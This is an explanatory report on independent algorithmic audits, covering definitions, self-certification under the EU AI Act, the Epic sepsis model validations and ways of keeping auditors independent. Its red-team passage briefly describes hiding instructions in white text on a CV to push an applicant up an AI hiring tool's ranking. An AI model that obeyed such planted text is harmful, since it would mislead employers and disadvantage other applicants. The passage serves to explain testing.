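# Independent Algorithmic Auditing: Standards, Repeatable Methods and the Supply of Qualified Auditors

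## What an independent algorithmic audit is

In an independent algorithmic audit, an outside party assesses an automated system, or the organisation that runs it, by comparing evidence with criteria stated in advance. The auditor then reaches a conclusion that others can use to hold someone to account. Auditors have examined tools that screen job applicants, recommendation systems on social media, software that scores criminal defendants, and large AI models. Much of the vocabulary comes from accounting, where an auditor checks a company's financial statements for the benefit of investors and lenders. Social scientists also use "audit" for a field experiment that tests employers or landlords for discrimination, and people who write about algorithms draw on both uses.

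As a result, the term is loosely defined. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and those that did mostly omitted the auditor's position, qualifications and skills.

### The parts of an audit

Suppose a vendor sells employers a tool that scores job applications and ranks the applicants, and recruiters interview only the people near the top. The auditee is the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines. Here it is the vendor, though it could instead be an employer that uses the tool. The auditor compares evidence against audit criteria, which are rules, thresholds or a standard. The evidence might be the tool's scores for past applicants, its code, the vendor's records or interviews with staff. The auditor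 then reaches a conclusion that somebody relies on, perhaps an employer deciding whether to buy the tool or a regulator deciding whether to act.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of two international standards bodies, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. A note to the definition places the requirements before the audit. This order matters because an auditor who chose the threshold after seeing the results could always find one that the tool passes.

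Drawing on their own practice of auditing hiring tools, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that audit criteria should be verifiable or observable, and precise enough for the auditor to give an unambiguous opinion on each. "The ranking shall be fair" is too vague. A workable criterion could require an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every group, a threshold that American employment specialists call the four-fifths rule. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the tool shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, the women's impact ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, and the tool does not meet the criterion. The auditor can report this result without settling whether 0.8 is the right threshold, because that is a question about the standard.

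*The five elements*, guidance from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales (ICAEW), requires an assurance engagement to have at least one intended user other than the party responsible for the information. By that test, a report that only the vendor will read is consulting work, even if the testing behind it is good.

### What the same tool looks like under other kinds of examination

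A benchmark test gives the tool a fixed set of tasks and produces a score, such as the percentage of cases in which its ranking matches that of experienced recruiters. This fits the ISO/IEC definition of testing, which is determining a characteristic by a set procedure. An employer cannot tell from a score of 87% alone whether the tool is good enough. The same test could serve as evidence in an audit if there were a stated requirement, an examiner separate from the developers and a reader who would act on the result.

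In a red-team exercise, people attack the tool. They might hide instructions to it in white text on a CV and see whether the applicant moves to the top of the ranking. One success proves that the weakness exists. But a red team looks where failures are easiest to find, so its results are a poor guide to how often ordinary applicants run into them. Nor does a red team that finds nothing show that the tool complies with any requirement.

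An impact assessment is a study of whom the tool could harm and how badly. Lam and colleagues distinguish it from an audit because organisations usually carry it out internally and because its result is open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks, whereas an audit must end in a determination such as pass or fail. The vendor's impact assessment might flag applicants with long career breaks as a group at risk, but an auditor would need a criterion before saying anything about them.

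Academic research is harder to separate from auditing, because some of it is auditing. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as the aim. They left out papers that treat fairness in the abstract or study hypothetical models trained by the researchers themselves, and still found 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. By their definition, a paper that sends matched applications through a vendor's actual tool and publishes the gap in results, so that the vendor has to answer for it, is an audit, while one that builds a toy ranking model to compare definitions of fairness is research. Lam and colleagues would not call the first paper an audit, since its researchers had no formal access to the system. That seems too strict, because researchers in such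 studies name a target, apply a standard and reach a conclusion that people act on, although they cannot base it on the vendor's full records.

### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the vendor checks its own tool. In a second-party assessment, the tool is checked by someone with a user's interest in it, such as an employer considering buying it. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the tool. A consultant whom the vendor hires and directs is still doing first-party work, because the classification depends more on control than on employment. Self-certification is an organisation's own declaration that it or its system meets a requirement.

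Much of the AI literature uses the same terms differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) use "second-party" for the auditee's contractors and "third-party" only for auditors with no contract. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls outsiders "external" if the auditee hires them and "third-party" if it does not. The labels for three possible assessors of the hiring tool are as follows.

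| Assessor | ISO/IEC | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Birhane and colleagues | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own audit staff | First party | First party | Internal | Internal |
| An independent firm that the vendor pays | Third party | Second party | Internal | External |
| A newspaper with no contract | Third party | Third party | External | Third party |

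This has led to at least one public dispute. Academics working under contract for pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. The company marketed the result as a third-party audit. Researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had paid for the study and several of the company's employees were co-authors. Standards bodies also differ on how to classify regulators. ISO/IEC counts consumer-protection regulators among the organisations with a user interest, which makes them second parties, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party.

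The ISO/IEC usage is more practical for anyone commissioning an audit. Where the law requires an audit, the auditee often selects and pays the auditor, so a rule against contracts between them would leave many legally required audits without a third party. But under the ISO/IEC usage, someone must show that a paid auditor is free of the client's control.

### What the auditor examines

An audit can examine a system's outputs, its design and data, or the organisation's controls. To check the outputs of a hiring tool, the auditor feeds in applications, or takes records of past ones, and looks at who ends up near the top. The tool's design and data include the code, the factors that affect the score and the past decisions on which the vendor trained it. To check controls, Lam and colleagues ask whether the vendor has somebody accountable for the risk of bias, whether that person has enough influence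 to change the product, and whether the person actually did the job before the auditors arrived.

Good results on one object are weak evidence about the others. Fair-looking rankings cover only the version and applicants sampled, and a well-run risk committee can oversee a biased tool. Lam and colleagues give an example that doesn't clearly belong to any one object. A recruiter's screen shows candidates in pages, and those on the first page are far more likely to hear back. Two applicants with almost equal scores can appear on different pages, so an auditor who compared average scores would miss most of the harm. The auditor would need to base the selection rate on who reached the first page.

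Auditors and researchers have focused mostly on the model, the component that produces the scores. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI were aimed at the model and only 3% at the full system. They also found an audit of melanoma-classification software in which the auditors claimed to cover the whole system but measured only the model.

### The steps

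A commissioned audit begins when someone appoints the auditor and agrees the fee, the duties and what the auditor may publish. ISO adds a check that the audit is feasible. An audit without an appointment, such as one by a newspaper, starts at the next step.

The next step is to define the scope, meaning which version of the tool, which jobs, which period and which groups of applicants the audit covers. Disputes about finished audits often start with the scope. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had set the confidence threshold at 80% instead of the 99% it recommended for public safety work, and the ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, take the case as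 a reason to audit systems under actual conditions of use rather than optimal ones. For the ranking tool, that means testing at the cut-off that recruiters apply, which may differ from the one in the vendor's manual.

Once the scope is settled, the auditor sets the criteria and arranges the access needed to assess them. For criteria about outputs, the auditor may only need to submit applications and read the rankings. Criteria about controls require access to documents and people.

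An auditor can run the tests, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, or check the evidence from tests the vendor ran, which they call indirect verification. Checking the evidence might involve watching the vendor's staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification, partly because it is more efficient and partly because auditors who do their own testing end up judging their own work. They concede that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. This weakness of indirect verification is serious if the vendor also chose the data, because the auditor could confirm that every calculation is correct even if the analysis covers the wrong applicants.

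In the findings, the auditor compares the evidence with each criterion. Here, the women's impact ratio is 0.75, below the threshold of 0.8, so the criterion is not met. The auditee may get a chance to correct factual errors in the draft. The auditor then issues an audit opinion, the formal conclusion on whether the criteria were met, and later checks whether the vendor fixed what failed. This follow-up matters more for software than for most products, because a vendor can retrain the tool a month after the report, and the opinion then applies to a version that nobody uses any more.

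An audit is credible if the auditor is independent and competent, the evidence is sufficient for the conclusion, and the criteria are public. It is repeatable if the same team, using the same method on the same system, gets the same result. It is reproducible if a different team also gets that result by following the documented method.

### Assurance, certification, accreditation and audit washing

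Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives a reader. Auditors offer two levels, "reasonable" and the lower "limited". Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifying or testing body is itself competent and impartial. For example, a certification firm might certify the ranking tool, while an accreditation body examines the firm. ISO/IEC cautions that a statement of conformity does not by itself carry any legal guarantee.

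Audit washing means using a weak or narrow audit to suggest that a system is sound. The vendor could commission an audit of how the tool treats men and women, pass it, and advertise the tool as independently audited even though nobody had looked at race or disability. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* gives an example from privacy regulation, in which Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period when courts had ruled against several of its services. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so they are easier to pass than an audit against somebody else's standard.

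### Where the practice came from

In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups and researchers worked together to survey race relations. Statutes did little to protect civil rights, so the groups relied on persuasion and needed facts about discrimination to make their case. In the 1970s, as Vecchione and colleagues recount, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which testers went through the process of looking for a home. The audits showed nationwide discrimination against Black tenants and buyers and influenced federal policy.

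Researchers later moved from live testers to fictitious written applications, which are cheaper and easier to match. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, giving each either a very white-sounding or a very African-American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks, about one for every 10 sent, compared with one for about every 15 for the others. Because the researchers assigned the names themselves, they could attribute the gap to the names. This method can miss discrimination that occurs after the callback, just as audits of ranking tools can miss what happens after the ranking. Only 13 of the more than 100 such hiring studies in one analysis followed applicants as far as a job offer, and the analysis found substantial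 further discrimination after the callback.

*The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) dates the start of algorithm audits in this style to the early 2010s. Some researchers replaced the fictitious applicant with a program that posed as a website user, while others worked from records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that courts used to predict reoffending and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. A later audit of commercial facial analysis systems found far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

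These investigators worked from outside, usually after a system had affected people, and most could see only its outputs. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) responded in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* with a framework for auditing a system throughout its development, modelled on practices in aerospace, medical devices and finance. Each stage produces documents that together form the audit report, and the findings can lead a company to abandon a product before launch. The auditors are the company's own employees, which makes this a first-party audit, but an outside auditor can later check the documents. Practice lagged behind the frameworks. "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point," Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the interviewers for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a study published in 2022.

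Legal duties followed soon after. New York City's rule on bias audits of hiring tools took effect in July 2023, and Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act required yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) quotes the standard for these audits as "a reasonable level of assurance". By September 2026, American proposals ranged from auditing simple tools in well-defined uses to placing outside assessors inside AI companies, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. Audit duties had also begun to reach frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

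## Judging what a company's own assessment can prove

Under self-certification, the vendor of the hiring tool can test it, compare the results with a set of requirements and sign a declaration that the tool meets them, all without hiring an auditor. The declaration rests on the company's word and, where the rules require it, a file of documents that a regulator can ask to see. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, allows this procedure for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, so buyers and regulators need to know how much such a declaration proves.

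### The case for letting companies assess themselves

Self-certification is cheap and quick because the company doesn't have to pay or wait for an outside assessor. This helps when developers keep changing the product. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after every substantial modification (European Commission, *Article 43*). A vendor that rebuilt its ranking tool each quarter might need four assessments a year, which would be hard to manage if it had to book an outside firm each time.

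Companies also know things about their systems that an outsider would have to ask for, such as which data the developers discarded and which earlier version failed. Data-protection rules can widen this advantage. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, for example on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias when no other data will do. One condition is that no other party receives or accesses the data. An outside auditor who wanted to rerun the developer's bias test on the same records would seem to need another legal basis.

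Qualified outsiders are also scarce. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), a report by the NTIA, a US government agency, says the supply of capable evaluators lags behind the pace of AI development. Anthropic, an AI developer, told the agency that talent is concentrated inside private labs. Databricks, a software company, said the field was too immature to support mandatory outside audits. Both companies have an interest in the answer, but the agency reached a similar view of the supply. It also said that strict independence rules shrink the pool of auditors, but loosening them may weaken the audits.

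An assessment by an outsider can also be poor. Some commenters told the NTIA that companies can "capture" the auditors they pay. The Center for Democracy and Technology argues that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. The fair comparison is therefore between self-assessment and the outside audits that companies can actually buy.

### What a declaration leaves out

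In its own assessment, a company chooses the criteria, the data and the definition of success, and it wants a good result. Readers see only the tests it reports. If a vendor tried its tool on five sets of applicants and published only the best figure, its declaration would look the same as if it had run a single test. A false declaration also carries little risk for the company unless someone checks it.

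Outright lying may be a smaller problem than a company misleading its customers with figures that are accurate on its own terms. For example, hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, to predict sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

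Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked this claim at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They compared the model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It caught only 183 cases, 7% of all sepsis cases, in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

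Most of the gap came from definitions. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic's method could therefore credit the model with identifying patients whom doctors had already identified. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of federal health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. But hospitals buy such a model to get a warning before their doctors notice sepsis, and Epic's figure was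 little evidence of how well the model does that.

The hospital used the model, so in ISO/IEC's terms this was a second-party assessment. It was possible because the hospital held both the scores and the records of what later happened to the patients, while a rejected job applicant has neither kind of data.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Epic's own tests at three sites gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, so this time the independent results supported the developer's claim. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged encounters did not involve sepsis, depending on the health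 system.

Epic's choices affected the result even here. On its recommendation, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. The better version has also spread slowly. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used it, while more than 100 still ran the original.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 outside studies of Epic's predictive models. The review could compare a pooled AUC with the developer's own figure for five of the models.

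| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC from outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

The outside figure is lower in every case, though only trivially for deterioration. Some decline is normal when a model is used at hospitals that didn't supply its training data, so the table is not evidence of bad faith. But it suggests that buyers should expect a developer's figure to be nearer the top of the range than the middle.

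A developer can publish very different results for the same model without saying anything false, depending on which definitions and patients it chooses. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of a sepsis prediction model at an American hospital group without showing staff the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they applied. The choice of patients mattered even more. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department, presumably because the many people who went straight home were easy to classify.

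### The EU AI Act's two routes

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to ensure that it undergoes a conformity assessment before it goes on sale or into use. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. On the first route, internal control, the provider does the whole assessment itself. Under *Annex VI*, it checks that its quality management system (its documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product) complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and confirms that the development process matches the documentation.

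On the second route, a notified body, an assessment organisation that a national authority has designated for this work, examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. The type of system usually determines which route a provider must take.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers, if the provider has fully applied the official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
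| The seven other listed areas, including employment, education and law enforcement | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under listed EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the law on that product prescribes | 2 August 2028 |

If a biometric system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities is assessed under the second route, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

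The hiring tool falls under employment, so its vendor will assess it without an outside body. This holds even if the vendor does not follow the harmonised standards, the technical standards that set out the Act's requirements in detail, whereas a biometrics provider that does not follow them must go to a notified body. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the seven other areas, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. A provider may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk, much as employers in New York decide for themselves whether the city's audit law covers them.

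The dates in the table replace the original ones, which were 2 August 2026 for the listed areas and 2 August 2027 for products. The European Union postponed them because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up arrangements for supervision and assessment. In late 2026, the Act does not yet oblige any provider to complete either procedure. Many existing systems may never have to undergo one, because the rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by August 2030 in any case. A vendor that starts selling its hiring tool in November 2027 and then leaves the design unchanged would not have to complete even a self-assessment.

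The AI Act has a further gap for AI in products. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body, mapped the procedures product by product in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law on that product already requires a third-party assessment. Where that law lets manufacturers assess their own products, the AI is exempt from the high-risk rules, even if it makes the product more dangerous. For example, custom-made medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment can avoid third-party assessment even when an error could kill the patient.

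The same researchers found that several product procedures include no audit of the manufacturer's quality management. The European Union has since added such an audit to the assessment of high-risk AI in most of the listed products and moved machinery to a separate regime, but the problem of classification remains.

### Singapore's move from self-testing to outside testers

Self-testing in Singapore began as voluntary. Companies can test their own systems with AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit. The country's approach rests on eleven governance principles, which officials have mapped to international frameworks, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*. Companies that use AI Verify work with a common set of tests, so their results are easier to compare than those from the EU's internal control. However, no law requires companies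 to use it, and they can keep poor results private.

Singapore has since brought in outside testers. The government's media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, its non-profit subsidiary, began a pilot in February 2025 and launched the Global AI Assurance Sandbox that July. The sandbox connects companies that build or use generative AI applications with specialist testers, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). In May 2026 the government announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, due to start by the third quarter of the year, according to the EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). It is introducing the scheme because testing services are still in "nascent supply", as the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* puts it, and businesses have trouble telling which firms are qualified.

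Accreditation is evidence of a tester's competence within a defined scope. It doesn't determine what the client asks the tester to measure, and taking part remains voluntary. A skilled outside tester who accepted Epic's definition of sepsis, for example, would probably have confirmed Epic's figure.

### Self-assessment with inspection and penalties

Defenders of self-certification can reply that nobody proposes to rely on trust alone. Tax authorities let people declare their own income, inspect some of the returns and fine those who cheat. A regulator could treat AI developers the same way and assign its few experts to the suspicious cases.

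Whether this works depends partly on arithmetic. A company that cares only about money will correct a fault if the expected fine exceeds the cost of correction:

chance of inspection × chance that the inspector finds the fault × fine > cost of correction

Suppose correcting the hiring tool would cost €2 million and the fine for a false declaration is €20 million. If the authority inspects one vendor in ten and finds the fault half the time, the expected fine is 0.1 × 0.5 × €20 million = €1 million, and the vendor saves money by keeping quiet. The authority would have to inspect more than one vendor in five, find faults more reliably, or impose a fine above €40 million. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost of being caught only if the finding became public.

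The amended AI Act provides much of this for some systems. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement arm for AI, may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and demand access to the system itself. It can also order a company to preserve data and appoint independent auditors to help it. A company that refuses an inspection can face penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of refusal. The Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and name the company.

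These powers mainly cover AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. A vendor with a small, specialised hiring model would answer to a national authority instead. Delays at national level were one reason for postponing the rules. The regulation requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

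Inspection can therefore make self-assessment credible, but the conditions are demanding. The authority needs enough skilled staff to make inspection a real possibility, and the fine has to exceed what a company saves by cheating. The company must keep the data and results of every test, including tests it didn't report, because an inspector cannot reconstruct them later. The rule the company assesses itself against must also be precise. An inspector who read Epic's files would have found the AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported, and could have objected only if a rule had already defined sepsis. This last condition is the furthest from being met, because the AI Act's standards are still late.

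### When self-certification is enough

Anyone deciding whether to accept a company's declaration can ask three questions about it. Self-certification is enough if the answer to all three is yes.

1. Did someone other than the company fix the requirement, including the definitions and the kind of data to test on?
2. Can an outsider repeat the check from records that the company must keep, and is there a real chance that somebody with the power to impose a penalty will do so?
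3. If the declaration is wrong, will the error come to light and be put right before it does serious harm?

The vendor's own declaration is enough to show that the hiring tool keeps a log of every ranking for six months, as a contract with an employer requires. The employer wrote the requirement, can check it in an afternoon and can withhold payment, and a missing log is unlikely to do anyone serious harm in the meantime. A declaration that the tool treats men and women equally fails the third question even if a regulator has set the threshold, because rejected applicants rarely learn how the tool ranked them or anyone else. Epic's first sepsis model failed the first question because Epic had chosen the definition, and the third because hundreds of hospitals were using the model before the Michigan researchers published their figures.

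## Appointing an auditor who is free of the company

When a vendor's own declaration is not enough, the vendor usually appoints the outside auditor. It also agrees the scope, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor may lose the client by failing the hiring tool, and may attract others by being known as lenient. These incentives can distort the result even if the auditor never lies, because the auditor may test only the versions the client suggests or accept a weak explanation for missing records.

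### How a client can influence its auditor

The crudest way for a company to influence its auditor is a fee that depends on the result, such as a bonus if the tool passes. A rule can easily ban such fees, but an auditor paid a flat fee still wants next year's contract. A flat fee can also be too low. If a proper test costs €40,000 and a firm offers to do it for €20,000, the firm will either lose money or skip part of the work. Anyone relying on an audit should therefore ask whether the fee could have covered a proper test.

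The vendor can also ask several firms how they would run the audit and hire the one with the easiest method. Credit ratings have the same problem because bond issuers choose and pay the rating agencies. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, mention a 2008 agreement in which New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge upfront, which makes it more expensive to consult several and keep only the best rating. A stronger remedy is to let a regulator or customer choose the auditor. Whoever chooses the auditor should also set the audit's scope, because a vendor could leave out the groups or job types on which its tool does badly.

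Other business with the vendor also puts pressure on the auditor. If the vendor pays the audit firm ten times as much for consulting as for the audit, an unwelcome finding puts the larger contract at risk. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. American law restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A ban on consulting also keeps auditors from judging systems they helped to design.

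Individual auditors may hope for a job with the client. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period between auditing a company and working for it. Early versions of California's AB 1405, a law on AI auditors, required 12 months in each direction, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The summary of the enacted version includes only a ban on seeking or accepting a job during the audit and a general rule against relationships that would impair independence.

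Rotation limits how many years an auditor can keep a client, which makes each client less valuable to the auditor. But a reputation for leniency still attracts the next client, and each new auditor has to learn the system. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation for company auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

In a random re-check, a second auditor repeats part of the first auditor's work without warning, and the first doesn't know in advance which part. This makes a false report more likely to be discovered. Duflo and colleagues tested random re-checks together with outside appointment and fixed fees.

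### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. The system's existing safeguards required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the Board to strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

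The researchers, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, worked with the Board over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to audits by private firms. They placed 233 plants at random in a treatment group and left 240 under the existing rules. For the treatment group they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
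- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

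Late in the second year, the college staff also repeated readings at a sample of control plants, so the researchers could measure false reporting in both groups.

Under the existing rules, false reporting was widespread. Auditors reported that 93% of control plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat readings were above the limit at 59% of them. The auditors' figures were also suspiciously close to the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, the share of readings that met the standard was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the repeat readings.

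In the treatment group this gap was 23 points smaller, a fall of about 80% in false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and these firms also reported more truthfully in the treatment group, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued. Treatment auditors put 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, but only 14% of the repeat readings fell there.

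The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the Board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the standard.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe an assigned auditor. A re-checked auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency if assignment were not random. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will skip them. Separate, non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year.

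### How far the result carries over to algorithms

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Algorithmic audits have the same conflict of interest, but many lack conditions that the reform relied on.

One condition was a number that somebody else could measure again. An impact ratio meets this condition even better than a pollution reading, because emissions change from week to week, while a second auditor with the same applicant records should get exactly the same ratio, provided the vendor has kept them. Judgements about an organisation are harder to re-check. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a risk officer has enough influence, and paying them to agree would reward guessing what the other will write.

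The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the authorities had cut off utilities at about 10% of them at least once in the year before the study. Where no authority acts on audits of algorithms, more truthful reports might not lead companies to change their systems.

Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms worked in the first year, and more volunteered for the new scheme than it needed. If only three firms can audit a large AI model and one of them has advised its developer, only two are left to choose from at random. The Gujarat reform was also expensive, with fees nearly double the old average before counting re-checks.

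The result therefore applies best to audits that compare a system's outputs with a numerical threshold, in a field with many auditors and an active regulator. A large customer could copy parts of the arrangement without a regulator. For example, an employer buying the hiring tool could pick the auditor, have the vendor pay a fixed fee into a separate account, and hire a second firm to repeat a fifth of the calculations.

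### What current rules require

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify Illinois as the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The table compares the independence clauses of this law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with those of other regimes. In California, AB 1405 governs registered AI auditors, and SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets criteria for auditors seeking state designation as "independent verification organizations". ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI.

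| Regime | Independence clauses |
|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 and its rules | The auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The auditor must have no conflict of interest with the platform and must not sell it other services related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after the audit. The limit is ten consecutive years of audits. The fee must not depend on the result. |
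| Illinois, SB 315 | Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The report must disclose conflicts of interest among the audit staff. |
| California, SB 813 | The auditor must not depend on the assessed party for its operations or management, and must be free of that party's control in reaching conclusions. It may accept payment from that party at market rates, but not payment that depends on the result. |
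| California, AB 1405 | The auditor must have no interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, and must not seek or accept a job with the auditee during the audit. Licensed accountants are exempt from some requirements under certain conditions. |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certification bodies must be impartial. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard that it supplements, bars them from consulting on management systems. |

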